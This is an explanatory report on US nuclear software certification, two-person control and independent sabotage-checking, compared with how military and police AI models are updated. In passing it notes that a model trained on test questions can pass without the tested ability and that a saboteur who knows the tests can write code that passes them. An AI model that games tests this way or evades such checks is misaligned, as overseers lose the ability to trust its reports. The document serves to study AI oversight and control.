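# Nuclear software certification and two-person control, and what they offer for updating autonomous military and police AI

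## What nuclear surety is, and why updates to armed AI raise a similar problem

Nuclear surety is the American military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, so that no one ever uses them by accident or without authority. The U.S. Air Force, which operates the country's land-based nuclear missiles and nuclear bombers, extends the idea to software. No code may run on a nuclear weapon system until the Air Force has certified it as fit for nuclear operations. A second safeguard, the two-person concept, forbids anyone from being alone where they could tamper with a nuclear weapon, its system or its critical components.

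Armed forces and police departments now face a related decision about which version of an AI system runs on every ship or patrol car. Equipment in the field receives new software every few weeks or months, often over a network. Some of that software is a trained model, an AI system whose behavior comes from numbers ("weights") set by training rather than from rules written by programmers. The nuclear rules are public and specify in detail who may approve a change and who must check it. They were written for weapons where one bad change could lead to a nuclear detonation.

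### The four standards

In the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), surety covers the policies, procedures and controls that ensure "no nuclear weapon incidents, unauthorized detonation, or degradation of weapon effectiveness". A weapon that has stopped working properly is therefore also a surety failure. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) adds accidents and hazardous exposure to radioactive material to the events that surety is meant to prevent.

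Four standards give the definition its content. Each calls for "positive measures", a term for design features, safeguards and procedures that exist expressly to keep the weapons safe and under control. The measures must prevent:

1. a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident or incident, or from one that a crew has jettisoned;
2. deliberate prearming, arming, launching or releasing of a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
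3. the same steps happening inadvertently, in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones;
4. unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized prearming, arming, launch or release.

In nuclear surety, to "prevent" an event officially means to minimize its chance, with no absolute assurance. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) rates the lifetime probability of an adverse nuclear event on a scale from one in ten to one in a trillion. Officials weigh that probability against the event's severity, which ranges from a local scattering of plutonium to a full detonation. The service's ordinary risk categories stop at "high", so it added "very high", "extreme" and "existential". A major command cannot accept risks at those three levels by itself. They go through the Office of the Secretary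 of Defense to establish who can accept them.

The new fourth standard replaces one that required "adequate security" and referred to a separate policy on protecting the weapons. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the acquisition official Deborah Rosenblum noted that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The new wording clearly covers tampering by software. It had not taken effect by July 2026, because the department delayed the change until the implementing manual and the service rules were revised. The department, since renamed the Department of War, still listed the 2014 manual, last changed in 2021, in its *DoW Manuals & Publications*.

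### Who does what

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a manual amended in August 2022, sets out the detailed requirements for code. More than 80 weapons safety experts have since met to rewrite it, according to Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*. The new version was expected to be published later in 2025, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), so some provisions may have changed.

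Under the 2022 text, the program office, which buys, maintains and changes a weapon system, has final responsibility for meeting the requirements and chooses the developer. The developer writes the software and documents that it complies. Where the rules call for one, an independent verifier with separate management, funding and technical means checks that work. The Air Force Safety Center (the "Safety Center") decides which requirements apply, approves the verifier and certifies that the design is safe. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center runs the certification program. Its commander signs the summary letter once every required step is complete, and its staff keep the official list of certified items, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, last amended in March 2026).

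Outside the Air Force, the National Security Agency certifies the software that it supplies in its own equipment, such as keys, codes and algorithms. The Department of Energy, which provides the warheads and bombs, qualifies the software in the equipment it supplies. The Air Force does not have to certify this software again as long as it runs in the conditions in which the agency qualified it, with the same processor architecture, clock rate, operating system and compiler.

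The people who want a change are therefore never the only people who judge it. For the weapons themselves, the separation is between departments. One aim of the Department of Energy's *DOE O 452.1G* (2026) is "dual-Agency judgment and responsibility" for surety, shared with the Department of War. For Air Force software, the separation is narrower, since the program office and the Safety Center both answer to the leadership of the same service.

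### From a human action to the weapon

Most software on a bomber or in a missile silo could fail without making a nuclear detonation more likely. The Air Force identifies the software that matters by starting from critical signals, which are commands or data transfers that help ready, launch or release a nuclear weapon, or make it safe again. The manual lists seven main types of critical signal.

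| Critical signal | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Authorize | An operator enters the code for the permissive action link, a coded lock on the warhead, or uses a similar mechanism |
| Prearm | The operator gives a first consent, still reversible, at the start of a nuclear mission |
| Launch | The rocket motors of a ground-launched weapon start |
| Release | The weapon separates from the aircraft |
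| Arm | The weapon becomes ready, so that a fuzing signal will operate its firing system |
| Navigation validation | The system confirms the target's location before it enables the fuze, and protects the targeting data |
| Safing | The system blocks launch or release, or disables the weapon's ability to detonate |

Each of these signals starts with what the Air Force calls human intent, the action of an authorized person. For safing, the Air Force assumes that intent. To prearm a bomb, for example, a crew member operates a control. The software checks that all the preconditions hold and only then assembles the prearm signal, a unique pattern of data. Neither the source code nor the configuration files may contain that pattern in a directly usable form. The signal travels across processors and data buses toward the bomb, and each routine directly responsible for passing it on must first verify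 the state of the system. After sending the signal, the software overwrites its own copy in memory.

Before the irreversible step of launch or release, the software must have received two distinct human affirmations that nobody could make by accident, such as prearming and then release. The last signal may be automatic only if people have already met that requirement earlier in the sequence. Cancelling is deliberately easier. Until launch or release, one human action is enough, and the software must then send a command to make the weapon safe ahead of all other traffic. The Air Force also warns designers against any system that would prearm a weapon automatically unless someone flipped a switch to stop it.

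Nuclear critical software is any software that can affect a critical signal, including by producing one that no authorized person asked for, or that can block or fail to pass on the command that makes the weapon safe. A component can handle a critical signal without being nuclear critical. For example, the U.S. Air Force does not count a component as affecting safety if it only converts the prearm signal from one digital format to another and encryption keeps it from interpreting the signal or meaningfully altering it.

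The program office must trace every critical signal from the human action to the weapon, and identify each component along the way, what it could do to the signal, and what protects the signal from it. The office must also design the system so that the components able to affect critical signals need as few updates as possible. This requirement suits a weapon whose job stays much the same for decades, but it suits AI less well, because much of AI's value comes from frequent change.

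### Who can change AI that is already in the field

Update authority is the power to decide what software or model runs on systems already in the field, together with the technical means to install it. Different people can hold the power and the means, and for equipment now in service, it can be hard to tell from public documents who holds which.

The U.S. Navy's Aegis Combat System is a good military example. It links a warship's sensors and weapons, and crews use it to detect, track and shoot down missiles and drones. *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026), from its maker, Lockheed Martin, describes how the system's AI is updated. Data from a mission goes to the company's AI center, where specialists analyze it and update the files of weights that Aegis uses, among other things, to tell real threats from other radar tracks. Work that once took weeks by hand now takes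 hours. The weights sit on top of a certified software baseline, and much of the testing is automatic. The company and the Navy want to move the processing onto the ship so that the system could learn in close to real time.

Lockheed Martin does not describe how new weights reach a ship at sea, or who in the Navy approves them. Other reporting shows that the Navy updates combat systems remotely. In Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025), the commander of Naval Surface Forces confirmed that forces fighting in the Red Sea had used a feedback loop 55 times in 15 months to make quick updates, with the help of over-the-air networks. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense lists radar, sonar and weapons among the systems that now receive updates this way. Military Embedded Systems reported that Rear Adm. Thomas Dickinson, the program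 executive officer for integrated warfare systems, has also described delivering fixes to ships already on deployment. So a contractor can produce a new model within hours and the Navy can change combat software on a deployed ship, but the public record does not document a delivery of new weights over the air. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has also reported continuing concerns about the stability of the underlying software in the Aegis display system and the SPY-1 radar.

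The police case is better documented, and the stakes of any single error are lower. Axon sells TASER weapons, body cameras and in-car cameras to American police forces. Its release notes for January and February 2026 describe a new recognition model for Fleet 3, its camera system for patrol cars (Axon, 2026). Axon rolled out the model in a firmware update, in phases between mid-December and late January. The model identifies which state issued a license plate and, when its confidence is high, suppresses alerts for plates that match a listed number but come from the wrong state. Axon turns the model on by default. A police agency may turn it off only after consulting Axon's support staff, and doing so turns it off on every Fleet 3 system the agency operates.

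License-plate readers affect which cars officers stop, though they are not weapons. Some of Axon's software is closer to the use of force. With a recent firmware version, an agency can choose whether a TASER 10 fires a cartridge when someone pulls the trigger in test mode. If the agency disables firing, the weapon ignores the pull and logs "Trigger Rejected". The setting applies only to test mode, and Axon's notes do not cover how the firmware gets onto the weapon. Even so, an officer's trigger pull already passes through software before a dart fires, much as a crew's commands pass through nuclear critical software before they reach a bomb.

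In all these examples, whoever controls the update can change how every unit behaves at once, whereas an officer or sailor who misuses a weapon misuses only that one. The people using the updated units may have no sign that anything is different. The surety standards were built to deal with this kind of risk. Honest mistakes also spread through updates. One version of Axon's View XL software blocked every device running it from receiving further automatic updates, so agencies had to install the repair by hand. A foreign intelligence service, a faction trying to seize power or a saboteur inside the vendor could use the same channel to cause harm deliberately.

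The nuclear comparison is weaker in one respect. Critical signals begin with a human decision, and the Air Force protects everything after it, but new weights in a radar's model can change what the crew sees before anyone decides. If the model starts to label an airliner as a missile, the order to fire may be genuine, and two people may affirm it in good faith. A weapon that selected its own targets would not give people even that late chance to catch the error. Any control borrowed from the nuclear rules would have to cover the model's outputs as well as the command path.

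Delaying an update can also be a surety failure, if lost effectiveness counts as one. For example, a ship's radar might fail to recognize a new drone because its updated model weights are still awaiting approval.

There are three competing approaches to updating armed AI. The first is to certify every update, so that no new code or weights reach a fielded unit until an independent body has examined and approved them. The second is to certify only a small, fixed core that can permit or block the use of force, and let the rest of the system change freely behind barriers that keep it from affecting the core. The third is to update fast, relying on automatic tests before release, close monitoring afterwards and the ability to withdraw a bad version quickly.

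## How a software change is certified

Suppose a bomber's software blocks the weapon-release signal until a sensor shows that the bay doors are open, and the program office wants a new version that reads two sensors and blocks the signal if they disagree. The nuclear rules treat changes of this kind most strictly because the new code helps control whether a critical signal goes forward. A mistake in the code, or a few lines that someone hid in it, could contribute to a release that nobody ordered.

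Under the U.S. Air Force's certification instruction, the change goes through four phases: identification, execution, fielding and sustainment. It may need both design certification, which covers the aircraft, its software and the written procedures for using them, and operational certification, which covers the people. The process has no shortcut for a change that, like this one, should make the bomber safer.

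### Identification

The program manager, who leads the program office, first works out with the major command that flies the bomber (the "operating command") whether the change could affect the aircraft's certification. If it could, the program office writes a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement, which describes the change and what the program manager thinks it might affect, from the connection with the bomb to the crews' training. The program manager approves the statement and sends it to the certification management team at the Nuclear Weapons Center.

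The door check lies on the path of the release signal, so the U.S. Air Force's software manual also requires the statement to include an analysis tracing that signal from the crew's action to the weapon, in enough detail to show which critical signals the update may affect. The program manager must submit all this at least 45 days before inviting contractors to bid, or before an equivalent milestone. The certifiers therefore usually hear of a change before anyone has written much of the code.

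The team circulates the statement to the "process owners", the offices that each control one part of certification. They include the Safety Center, the Nuclear Weapons Center's own surety division and the operating command. If none of them sees any certification work to do, the team sends the program manager a "no impact" letter. The team may still use the letter to request some paperwork, such as a corrected entry on the official list of certified items, but the review ends there. The door check would almost certainly not get such a letter.

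Instead, the team writes a basic certification requirements plan, which names the tasks the program office must complete and the evidence it must supply. The program manager expands this into a full plan that sets out how and when the office will do the work. Every process owner concerned must sign the full plan, and the Safety Center separately approves the parts on safety design and safety rules. Any of them can hold up the change by refusing to sign. If the project changes course, the program manager must revise the plan and collect the signatures again.

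The weakest point in this phase is its first step. The certifiers rely on the program office or the operating command to tell them about a change, and a program manager who wrongly thinks a change is harmless may never file a statement. As safeguards, the Safety Center decides doubtful cases about what needs safety certification, and later inspections may uncover an unreported change. But a company that updates police or military AI would also be tempted to classify an update as minor, probably with less oversight.

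### Execution

Once the team has approved the plan, the program office can start on the certifications. A change can need up to five, and the plan specifies which ones.

| Certification | What the evidence must show | Who can grant or withhold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compatibility (design) | The aircraft and the weapon work together physically, functionally and in the expected environment | The Nuclear Weapons Center's surety and certification division |
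| Safety design (design) | The hardware and software meet the nuclear safety criteria | The Safety Center |
| Safety rules (design) | Operating restrictions keep the weapon system within the four surety standards | The Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Technical orders (design) | The written procedures are complete, accurate and safe | The agency that manages the technical orders |
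| Operational | The unit's people can operate and maintain the system safely | The operating command |

The door check might need little compatibility work. The Nuclear Weapons Center and the Department of Energy's Sandia National Laboratories would decide whether to test the equipment the crew uses to monitor and control the bomb. The center would then issue or update a statement that defines the aircraft's certified configuration.

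The Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group drafts the safety rules for each weapon system. Its members come from the Air Force, the combatant commands, the Department of Energy and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and someone from the Safety Center chairs it. If the group finds that the existing rules are adequate, they stay unchanged and the Safety Center forwards a letter confirming the finding.

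Most of the effort would go into the safety design. The program manager has to document compliance in a nuclear surety evaluation, which lists the applicable criteria, the tests and analysis, any discrepancies and how the program office dealt with them, and any restrictions that could compensate for faults the office did not correct. The Safety Center must receive the evaluation at least 60 days before the certified software is needed for the bomber, or 120 days before the surety group meets if the change requires a formal safety study.

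The program manager is not a neutral judge of the program office's own work. The U.S. Air Force's surety instruction (as amended in April 2022) recommends an outline for the evaluation, which opens with a recommendation either to certify or to certify with restrictions. The outline has no option to recommend refusal, so in practice a refusal has to come from someone else. The Safety Center can ask the Nuclear Weapons Center, or another organization it approves, for a second evaluation to confirm that the first is correct and complete.

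An independent verifier must also search the door-check code for mistakes and sabotage. If the verifier finds a discrepancy in the version intended for release, the Safety Center or its delegate decides whether it matters for safety. If it does, the developer must fix or mitigate it. The Safety Center sends its safety design certification letter to the Nuclear Weapons Center only after all this work is complete.

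This letter leaves open whether the new check makes the bomber less useful. Under the software manual, a release signal that fails to get through is generally a reliability problem, not a safety problem, although a failure to carry out a crew member's decision to cancel is a safety problem. The Safety Center might therefore find the design safe even if the two sensors often disagreed, which could leave a crew unable to drop a weapon on a valid order. The operating command, which helps with testing and controls the release of the software to units, is better placed to object on those grounds.

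Operational certification is the command's responsibility. Its personnel must be trained in their tasks and in nuclear surety, and must belong to the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, which continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons to guard against insider threats. For a new system or a significant modification, the unit may also have to earn a "Ready" rating in an initial nuclear surety inspection. The command and the Safety Center decide together whether a change needs an inspection, and adding a second door sensor might not. Even an AI update that looks small could sometimes justify an inspection, because a crew that has learned when the old radar model tends to be wrong does not know when the new one will be.

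When the design work is complete, the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center can sign a Design Certification Summary. After the command confirms that the first unit is ready, the commander signs the Nuclear Certification Summary, and the bomber's new software is nuclear certified. The commander can stop a change whose file is incomplete, but the instruction gives the commander no separate test of whether the change is a good idea.

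### Whole releases and identical copies

The software manual discourages program offices from submitting a "partial" release, meaning one with known defects that may need an update before certification. An office would be doing this if it submitted the door check now and planned to fix a known fault in the same software next month. The Safety Center may reject a partial release, and submitting one saves the program no time. The developer can deliver the software in stages while building it, but the program office must submit a final version for certification. That version must meet every nuclear surety requirement unless the office has an approved exception.

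The Safety Center also certifies the release as a whole, so it will not approve the new door check on its own. The Air Force's reason is that certifying one component ignores how it interacts with the others. Code that is safe by itself can become unsafe when it shares a processor or an area of memory with other code. For instance, the door check might work perfectly in isolation but use so much processor time that a command to make the weapon safe arrives late.

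The program office may field only the configuration that the Air Force certified. Someone has to demonstrate that the operational version is identical to the certified one, for example by comparing the two bit by bit. Without this rule, a person who wanted to tamper with the bomber could wait until the reviewers had finished and then swap the file.

Both rules could apply to a trained model. The manual's definition of software includes configuration and data files that affect what a weapon system does, so a file of weights would probably count. Checking whether two such files match is easy and doesn't require understanding how the model works. A match shows that the fielded model is the one the reviewers approved, but not that they were right to approve it.

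The rules would be much harder to reconcile with the plan for Aegis to learn aboard ship in near real time. A model that adjusts its own weights stops matching the certified copy after the first adjustment. The Air Force already forbids nuclear software that can modify its own instructions. Even if Aegis did not learn aboard ship, every new set of weights would be a new release that had to be certified as a whole. A developer who produces new weights within hours would soon have several releases waiting for certification.

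### Exceptions

A program office that cannot meet a requirement needs a deviation, which is formal approval to depart from that specific requirement. For example, the bomber's old cockpit display might be too slow to warn the crew in time that the two door sensors disagree. The manual advises getting a deviation even if the office is only unsure that it can comply.

If the Air Force tightens a criterion after certifying a system, the system can keep operating without a deviation. Once the program office modifies the system, however, the current criteria apply. Even a modest improvement can therefore subject an old design to requirements it was never built to meet, which gives the office a reason to leave old code alone. A similar rule for AI could discourage the small safety fixes that regulators would most like to see.

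The surety instruction divides deviations into three categories:

- A technical deviation provides essentially the same level of surety as the original requirement. It can last indefinitely.
- A temporary deviation allows a substandard condition to continue for up to 12 months.
- A permanent deviation accepts a vulnerability because a fix is infeasible or not cost-effective. It needs approval only once and has no expiry date, but the command must review it every year.

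Temporary and permanent deviations always require compensating measures, which are actions that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For the slow display, the measure might be a step in the crew's checklist to read both sensors directly. An isolated technical deviation normally needs no such measure, but two or more may need one if together they create a vulnerability. Any request to depart from a design requirement also needs one, so the door check would require a compensating measure.

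The time limits for temporary and permanent deviations leave a gap between one year and four, because the instruction's glossary describes permanent deviations as lasting more than 48 months. The chapter on deviations sets no limit on renewing a temporary one, so a program office might use renewals to cover a problem that takes two years to fix.

For a design problem like the slow display, the program manager can write a memorandum explaining the conflict, its effect on surety and the proposed compensating measures. The operating command notes whether it supports the request. The Safety Center then tells the program manager to comply, obtain a deviation, or change the system or the documents. If the program office relies on alternative measures to reduce the risk, it must also estimate the probabilities and show that the overall risk is no worse than "high", the top of the ordinary scale.

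Deviations from operating rules are different, since the head of a major command can approve them and accept the operational risk. But if the commander approves one that the Safety Center has not endorsed, the Safety Center may deny or remove the safety design certification, which the item needs to take part in nuclear operations. The Safety Center can therefore resist a commander who is impatient for a new capability, at least as long as nobody higher up intervenes.

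All deviations are recorded. Each year the major commands report theirs to the Safety Center, which analyzes their combined effect on surety, because deviations that are tolerable alone may together weaken the same system. The center sends its findings to the Air Force chief of staff. The record also makes a permanent deviation harder to forget, but the annual review does not require anyone to fund the repair.

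### Fielding

Certified software still needs authorization before it goes on any aircraft. The program manager recommends the release, and the operating command decides whether to authorize it and with what restrictions, if any. The command can block a change even if every certifier has approved it. Once the release is authorized, the program manager issues a time compliance technical order, or an interim version of one, which directs units to make a one-time modification. People at the unit receive this formal instruction to install the software regardless of how the file is delivered.

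The Air Force records the result on the Master Nuclear Certification List, an online database that is the sole authority on whether equipment, software and facilities are certified. An item marked "Design" has passed the design reviews but is not yet authorized for nuclear operations, while one marked "Nuclear" is authorized. The entry also shows any restrictions on use. Software components that went through independent safety verification should be listed separately from ordinary software, so that people can tell why an entry changed.

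A bomber can receive new software before this process is complete, because conventional missions may need it sooner. The command can release the door check for conventional use only, or to let a unit train for its operational certification. The aircraft could not then use it on a nuclear mission. The Air Force is in effect certifying a use of the software, so the same code can be approved for one job and prohibited for another. A police department could similarly certify a camera model to search recorded video without certifying it to alert officers to stop a car.

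The Nuclear Weapons Center normally updates the list on the last working day of each month, but it can make urgent changes at any time. Units with a nuclear mission must check at least monthly for changes that affect them. NATO allies that host American weapons cannot log in to the database, so they rely on a spreadsheet extracted from it. The system suits equipment that changes slowly. If a product changed every few weeks, a unit that checked once a month could miss an entire version.

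### Sustainment and decertification

The software stays in the sustainment phase until the Air Force modifies, retires or decertifies it. During this time, the program office and the process owners check deficiency reports, routine tests and inspections for problems. The surety group periodically reviews the whole weapon system against the four standards. If the program office wants to revise the door check again, it goes back to the identification phase and writes a new impact statement.

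The Safety Center can remove an item's safety design certification if analysis, testing or experience in use shows that the item is not safe enough. Any Air Force agency can recommend removal if it provides evidence. The Air Force can also bar a single item from use with nuclear weapons at any time and for any reason, without decertifying the rest. If one bomber's computer were damaged, for example, the list would show a restriction against its serial number while the other aircraft kept flying with the same software.

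The Safety Center gives notice of a decertification by writing to the Nuclear Weapons Center, with copies to the commands' safety offices. Units then have to act on the notice, because decertification does not itself disable the software on the aircraft. A company that updates patrol cars over a network could withdraw a bad model from all of them much faster, unless the bad version also broke the update channel, as one of Axon's did.

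## Independent verification that looks for sabotage

Before the bomber's new door check could receive its safety certification, an outside team would have to examine the code for any flaws planted on purpose. The Air Force requires this only for its most dangerous software. Other software gets one of two lighter checks, and the Safety Center decides which.

### Three levels of checking

Nuclear safety regression testing is the lightest check. After a change to certified software, the developer repeats existing tests to confirm that critical signals still work only when authorized, that commands to make the weapon safe always work, and that the changed software still connects properly with safety-critical software. The program office may, but need not, have another organization run the tests. The U.S. Air Force considers this level appropriate only if the developer has not changed the nuclear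 code and the Safety Center has independently judged that the change is unlikely to affect nuclear functions.

Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE, or technical evaluation) requires an independent verifier. The verifier analyzes the requirements, design and code during development, to catch faults before they spread into later stages, and then checks the finished software against the safety criteria. The verifier may use the developer's test procedures, because at this level the Air Force treats any fault as unintentional.

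Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA, or cross-check analysis) includes everything in a technical evaluation but drops the presumption of honesty. The verifier must also establish that the software performs only authorized functions, and only when authorized. To do so, the verifier writes its own procedures for finding sabotage and unintended actions. If the developer has written similar procedures, the verifier may see them only after finishing its own.

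| | Regression testing | Technical evaluation | Cross-check analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the work | The developer, or an organization the program office picks | An independent verifier | An independent verifier |
| What it must establish | The change has not disturbed any critical signal | The software meets the safety criteria | The software meets the criteria and does nothing else that could endanger safety |
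| Where the tests come from | The developer | The verifier, who may borrow the developer's | The verifier, who must write its own tests for sabotage |
| How the testers protect their own work | Industry-standard security | Industry-standard security | Special measures against sabotage of the check itself |

For both independent checks, the verifier turns the safety requirements in the certification plan into high-level objectives, breaks these down into detailed requirements and designs tests for each one. It then traces the links between them to make sure it has covered every requirement. The Safety Center has to approve the verifier's plan before the verifier carries it out.

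Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026) lists the outcomes that a cross-check analysis must rule out. These include unauthorized arming and launch, delivery of a weapon outside the planned boundary of its target, a false status display that could degrade surety, and the release of cryptographic codes to people who shouldn't have them.

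Ruling out unwanted behavior is much harder than showing that a feature works. Analytic Design Laboratories, a small company that proposed software tools for this work, used the example of a missile that must not launch without authorization codes. A tester can enter valid codes and see whether the software accepts them, but showing that there is no other way to launch the missile requires accounting for every path through the program, including any a saboteur has disguised. The verifier therefore reads the source code as well as running the software, and the Air Force's coding rules require developers to keep that code readable.

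Air Force documents differ on whether the most dangerous code must always go through a cross-check. *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)*, a military standard, allows either a cross-check or another independent review called independent validation and verification. The missile command's 2026 instruction allows the same choice but outlines only the cross-check. The guidelines in the 2022 software manual are stricter and call for a cross-check of any component that can affect a critical signal.

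### Which changes get which check

The Safety Center uses a set of guidelines to match changes to checks. Suppose the bomber's developer makes four changes, one at a time.

| Change | Check | Deciding rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new display format, in software that exchanges data with critical code but does not normally affect critical signals | Regression testing | An unexpected interaction could still affect a signal |
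| A rebuild of critical code with the same tools and the same source code | Regression testing | The developer should show that the critical code is identical to the certified version |
| A rebuild of critical code with a new compiler | Cross-check analysis | New build tools call for the same level of check as the code they build |
| A change to the code that validates the release signal | Cross-check analysis | Any component that validates a critical signal gets this check |

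The rule in the third row is needed even though nobody has edited the source code. A compiler translates source code into the instructions a processor runs, and two compilers can translate the same line differently. One of them might wrongly treat a safety check as redundant and remove it. The verifier in this case concentrates on the effects of the new tools. The same rule applies if the program office moves the software to a different processor.

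The display change could also move up a level. If the display software shares memory with critical code, without a partition between them, it needs a cross-check even if it only draws symbols on a screen, because a fault in it could overwrite the critical code's data. Designers can avoid much of this checking by keeping the two apart.

None of these changes requires a technical evaluation. That evaluation is for software such as programs that carry targeting data within the aircraft, most programs that supply navigation information, and test equipment that could wrongly pass a damaged safing component. The Air Force is right to include test equipment, because a faulty tester can hide faults in everything it tests. A developer that relied on automated tests to approve AI updates would also need someone else to check those tests.

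A large update may need different checks for different components. The Safety Center can also order regression testing when several changes to uncertified components might together affect critical signals, even if the program office spread them over several releases. Without this power, a developer could make a large change through a series of small ones that would not attract attention individually. A vendor that updated its AI every few weeks could do this unintentionally.

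The guidelines classify software by its effect on critical signals, so they leave out software that only influences the human decision beforehand. For example, the software crews use to plan aircraft missions needs no safety design certification. The Air Force reasons that an operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. By the same reasoning, a model that recommended targets to an officer would avoid the checks as long as the officer typed in the targets.

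The navigation rules come closer to what AI would need. A bomber may combine position data from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an inertial system and a radar. Neither source then needs a technical evaluation, because an error in one should not match an error in the other. The software that merges them into a single position would most likely need a full cross-check, because it can undo the benefit of having two sources. A similar concern would apply to a model that combined a warship's sensor readings into one label for each radar track.

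The missile force also certifies some checking programs without certifying the programs whose output they check. A program called MERGER, which is not nuclear certified, produces the databases for the launch sites, and a separate certified program called QUICK verifies the data. An AI developer could try the same division, using a simpler, certified program to check the proposals of a model that can be updated. This would work only where a simple program can tell a bad proposal from a good one. That may be possible for a map of places where a drone must not fire, but probably isn't for deciding whether a man is holding a rifle or a rake.

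### Keeping the verifier independent

The verifier must have its own management, funding and technical means, and it must not belong to the same company as the developer. If both are government organizations, they can share the head of a major command or agency, but no manager below that level. The program office must document these arrangements, and the manual advises it to review the verifier's activity with the Safety Center at least once a year.

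The verifier is less independent of the program office than of the developer, because the program office chooses it, with the Safety Center's approval. For the Minuteman III, the current U.S. land-based nuclear missile, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center awards the verification contract and also houses the missile's program office. The verifier has no stake in the developer's success, but it depends for business on the organization that wants the software in the field. AI companies that hired their own auditors would create a worse conflict of interest, because the developer would be the auditor's customer and no equivalent of the Safety Center would have to approve the choice.

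The rules also bar a developer from hiring a former member of the verification organization for the same program until three years after that person last worked there, or the length of the latest release cycle if that is longer. If the bomber's last two official releases were five years apart, the wait would be five years. The developer can still employ the person on another program. For AI that changes every few weeks, the wait would always be three years.

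This bar presumably keeps people who know the tests away from those who might want to evade them, and makes verifiers less likely to go easy on a future employer. The manual's rules on verification don't bar a verifier from hiring the developer's former staff, who might then review their own code.

Everyone on the verification team signs a nondisclosure agreement, and the team may not share its plans, test configurations or methods with the developer. Its discrepancy reports should not let the developer work out which procedure exposed a fault. If a technical evaluation team borrows the developer's tests and improves them, it may not give the improved versions back. A developer who knew how a fault was found could probably fix it faster, but a saboteur who knew the tests could write code that behaved perfectly during each of them. With trained models, secrecy matters for honest developers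 too, because a model that has trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability that the test measures.

The verifier should also use the same compiler and related programs (the "tool chain") as the developer, but it has to get its own copies from the original supplier. The developer should hand over only what the verifier needs to reproduce its working environment. The two may use the same laboratory at different times, though for a cross-check they need a justification and government-approved oversight. A cross-check team must also use a record-keeping system that ties each change to the person who made it, so that nobody can quietly alter the code or tests and later deny it.

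A verifier that finds an apparent act of sabotage must report it directly to the Safety Center, so the program office cannot suppress the report, even if the saboteur works there. Under the manual, however, verifiers should also give the program office all discrepancy reports, with no stated exception for suspected sabotage. A guilty official there could therefore learn of an investigation early.

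The final verification report has a similar weakness. The software manual requires the verifier to send it directly to the Safety Center. For missile software, Air Force Global Strike Command describes a different route, in which the contractor sends the report to the program office, which approves it and includes it in the certification package for the Safety Center. The Safety Center may receive both versions. If it received only the version approved by the program office, that office could press for softer wording about its own software before the Safety Center saw the report.

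When missile software fails the cross-check, the command's operations staff must decide whether to continue with the program, and any plan to fix the fault must allow for the time and cost of another cross-check. This gives developers a strong reason to get the code right the first time. It may also tempt officials to argue that a fault does not affect safety, because the command can field software with known discrepancies if its own safety office and the Safety Center both agree that surety is unaffected.

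### Rebuilding the program from its source

A dishonest developer could show the verifier clean source code and deliver a program built from different code. The last step of both independent checks is meant to catch this. The verifier uses its own copy of the tools to compile the source code it has examined, then compares the result, bit for bit, with the program the developer delivered. Where necessary, the verifier disassembles the files, turning the machine instructions back into a form people can read, to see what differs.

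A match between the rebuilt program and the delivered one is strong evidence that the delivered program came from the source code the verifier read, and that nobody secretly added instructions on the developer's computers. Comparing the software on an aircraft with the certified copy cannot show this, because both are already compiled. The software manual's wording is surprisingly weak for such an important check. It says that verifiers "should" compare the rebuilt and delivered programs, but uses "shall" for mandatory steps. The missile command treats the comparison as a normal part of the process.

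The match cannot show that the source code is safe. If the verifier missed a hidden flaw when reading the code, both copies will contain it and still match.

The comparison also depends on the supplier's compiler being uncorrupted. The verifier gets its copy from the supplier, so it could detect a compiler that someone had altered at the developer's office. If the supplier itself had shipped a corrupted compiler to every customer, both builds would contain the same hidden instructions and would match. Using two unrelated compilers would reduce this risk, but their outputs would normally differ even when nothing was wrong, so a bit-for-bit comparison would no longer work.

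A trained model has no source code in this sense. The closest equivalent would be for the verifier to repeat the training with the same data, code and random choices, and then compare the weights. For a large model, this could cost about as much as the original training. The weights might still differ, because processors working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences this causes can grow during training. An exact match would show that the developer had disclosed the data, code and random choices it actually used, but it would not show what the model had learned from them.

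### Looking for weaknesses in the whole weapon system

A cross-check analysis checks a particular piece of software for sabotage. The Air Force also commissions unauthorized launch studies, which examine how someone could get around the safety and security features of a whole weapon system. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019), the studies are meant to find weaknesses that one or more people could exploit, openly or secretly, with or without authorized access. Officials use the findings to judge a design or modification, decide which components need special control, and write safety rules. The practice is decades old, as the U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch and Launch Action Studies* (1993) replaced a regulation from 1987.

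The companies that build or supply the system may not carry out the study. Anyone who gains access to the findings accepts a permanent ban on serving in the two-person teams that operate, maintain or control nuclear weapon systems. The ban keeps people who know the system's weaknesses out of jobs where they could exploit them. People who want to keep such jobs may decline access without penalty.

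A similar study of patrol-car software might examine who at the vendor could send a false list of wanted plates to every car, and which safeguards would stop them. The Air Force's ban would be hard to copy at a small AI company, where the engineers who best understand the update system's weaknesses often also run it. A larger vendor could at least keep the people who study attacks from approving releases.

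### Minuteman and the public record

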